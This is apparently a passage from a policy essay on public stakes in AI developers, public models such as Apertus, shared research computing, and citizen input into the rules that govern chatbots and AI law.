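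The government already profits when AI companies do, because the federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of their taxable profits. This is a little like owning 21 percent of each company without votes, so a passive stake of 5 percent would add only modestly to the government's interest in their success. But the tax applies to every profitable company, whereas a stake in a few developers would give the government a reason to protect them from new competitors.

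Other critics, on both the left and the right, fear that shareholding would merge state and corporate power. Wilkins and Tucker cite two prominent anti-Trump Republicans who called the administration's stakes socialism or communism, and the economist Robert Reich, who likened them to Nazism. These comparisons are overblown, but a government can put pressure on a company it partly owns without leaving much evidence. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, it had to issue a formal designation, which a judge could review. A government that owned half the company could ask its directors in a private meeting to change a model's rules.

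Kalash's remedy is to put the shares in a separate public fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial mandate. Norway's oil fund works somewhat like this. It owns small stakes in thousands of companies and can't hold more than 10 percent of any one. It also invests only abroad, so it doesn't own the companies that Norwegian ministries regulate. An American AI fund couldn't invest only abroad, because most of the companies it would want to own are American.

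Even Norway hasn't removed the conflict. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the ethical rules the fund had used to exclude companies, partly because the government feared the rules could force the fund to sell its large holdings in American technology companies.

A fund without voting rights is probably still the safest form of public ownership, since a president who captured it would gain money but no control over the models. The public would have to get its say through laws that apply to every developer, whether or not the fund owns part of it. Sanders would reply, fairly, that those laws have been slow to arrive, but Congress would have to pass his bill too.

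### Shares for the rest of the world

According to the findings in Sanders's bill, AI derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", but the money would go only to Americans. If the fund shared $350 billion a year among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43. American politicians have little reason to propose this, because most of the people who would gain can't vote in American elections.

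Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model, set out in a 2025 working paper, would spread ownership through the sale of shares. One or more private companies would develop artificial general intelligence and sell shares to investors from any country. The companies would operate under stronger corporate governance rules and their host country's safety laws. Bostrom compares this model with a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project and with international bodies like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He argues that his model does well on a combination of inclusiveness, practicality and good incentives, especially if there is little time to build new institutions.

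Shares could also reduce the danger of sabotage. A government whose pension funds owned part of the leading developer would lose money if it attacked the developer's data centres. It would also have less to fear from the developer's success, because its citizens would share in the profits. Offering such shares would be the kind of concession by a rising side that Fearon describes.

But shares go to people who have money. Norway's fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian and could buy many shares, while most Kenyans have little or nothing to invest. Poorer countries would need somebody to give them shares, and Bostrom's model doesn't require anyone to do that. Owning shares may also bring little influence, as it does for Anthropic's public investors.

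Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host country to respect their property. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Officials in Beijing would have noticed that a country can lose access to its foreign assets during a conflict. A Chinese stake in an American developer would be a strong reason for restraint only if Beijing expected to collect on it after relations had broken down.

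### Publicly built models and shared computing

Governments could also build AI for the public. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a "public option", meaning models that public bodies develop openly and offer to everyone. People could then choose a system not designed to maximise profit, and private companies would have to compete with it.

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public AI model, along with its weights, training data and methods. Outsiders can therefore inspect and rebuild it in ways that most open-weight models don't allow. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth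 of the usual 10²⁶ threshold for frontier models.

A model of that size can translate documents or help a tax office answer letters, but it can't match the systems that a leading company or an army uses. A frontier public model would cost many billions of dollars and need replacing every year or so. Ministers might also want it to favor them. Publishing the training data makes such a bias easier to find, and an independent university is a better choice than a ministry to run the project.

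Shared computing is a cheaper option. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, has argued that American research suffers because AI companies now keep so many discoveries to themselves. University researchers with enough chips could make and publish more discoveries and check the companies' claims. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though building it will require money from the legislature.

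The US government is relying more on companies to support scientific research. The Russian-language news report *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) describes a platform called National Compute, which will offer researchers $100 million in computing credits. It will combine university and laboratory clusters with commercial cloud services, and is meant to have two gigawatts of capacity by 2030. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD are contributing more than $1 billion to the wider scientific programme as the government cuts its own research budgets.

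The credits will help many researchers who now have almost no access to advanced chips. But Anthropic's own spending commitments, nearly all for computing, are about 9,000 times as large. Researchers who depend on donated computing may also hesitate to criticise the donors. The platform includes a service that will test AI models for government agencies. The test criteria will be confidential so that developers can't train their models to pass. Developers will still decide whether to deploy a model.

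### Asking the public

Neither a public model nor a dividend lets people decide how the leading private models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, to propose rules for a chatbot online and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 proposals and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the proposals with wide support into a constitution and trained a model on it.

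About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on impartial answers and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules did as well as the standard one at language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions the researchers tested. The experiment showed that public input need not make a model worse, but it left out the statements on which people disagreed most, where a society most needs a fair procedure.

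The result didn't bind Anthropic. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries about its Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined or postponed others. Both companies chose the question, ran the process and decided what to do with the answers.

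Public input has more force when a legislature takes it up. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to recruit people for an online discussion of scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The roughly 450 people who took part favoured making platforms responsible for the scams they carried. A few months later, the legislature passed a law that requires platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements. The panel had no legal power over the legislators, whose choice was easy because few voters defend scams.

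Ireland used a citizens' assembly for a much more divisive question, abortion. Ninety-nine randomly selected people heard evidence over several weekends and recommended changing the constitution. Their recommendation was not binding, but a parliamentary committee examined it, and in 2018 two thirds of voters approved the change in a binding referendum.

A similar process could decide some questions about AI, such as whether a model should follow a head of state's orders when a court has ruled them unlawful. Randomly selected members have no election campaign to fund and no career in the industry to protect, so a company would find it harder to buy their votes than those of legislators. Whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing papers could still steer the members, especially on a technical subject, and an AI system that summarised the evidence could do so less visibly. An assembly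 also takes months, so it suits general rules much better than urgent decisions, such as whether to stop a training run within days.
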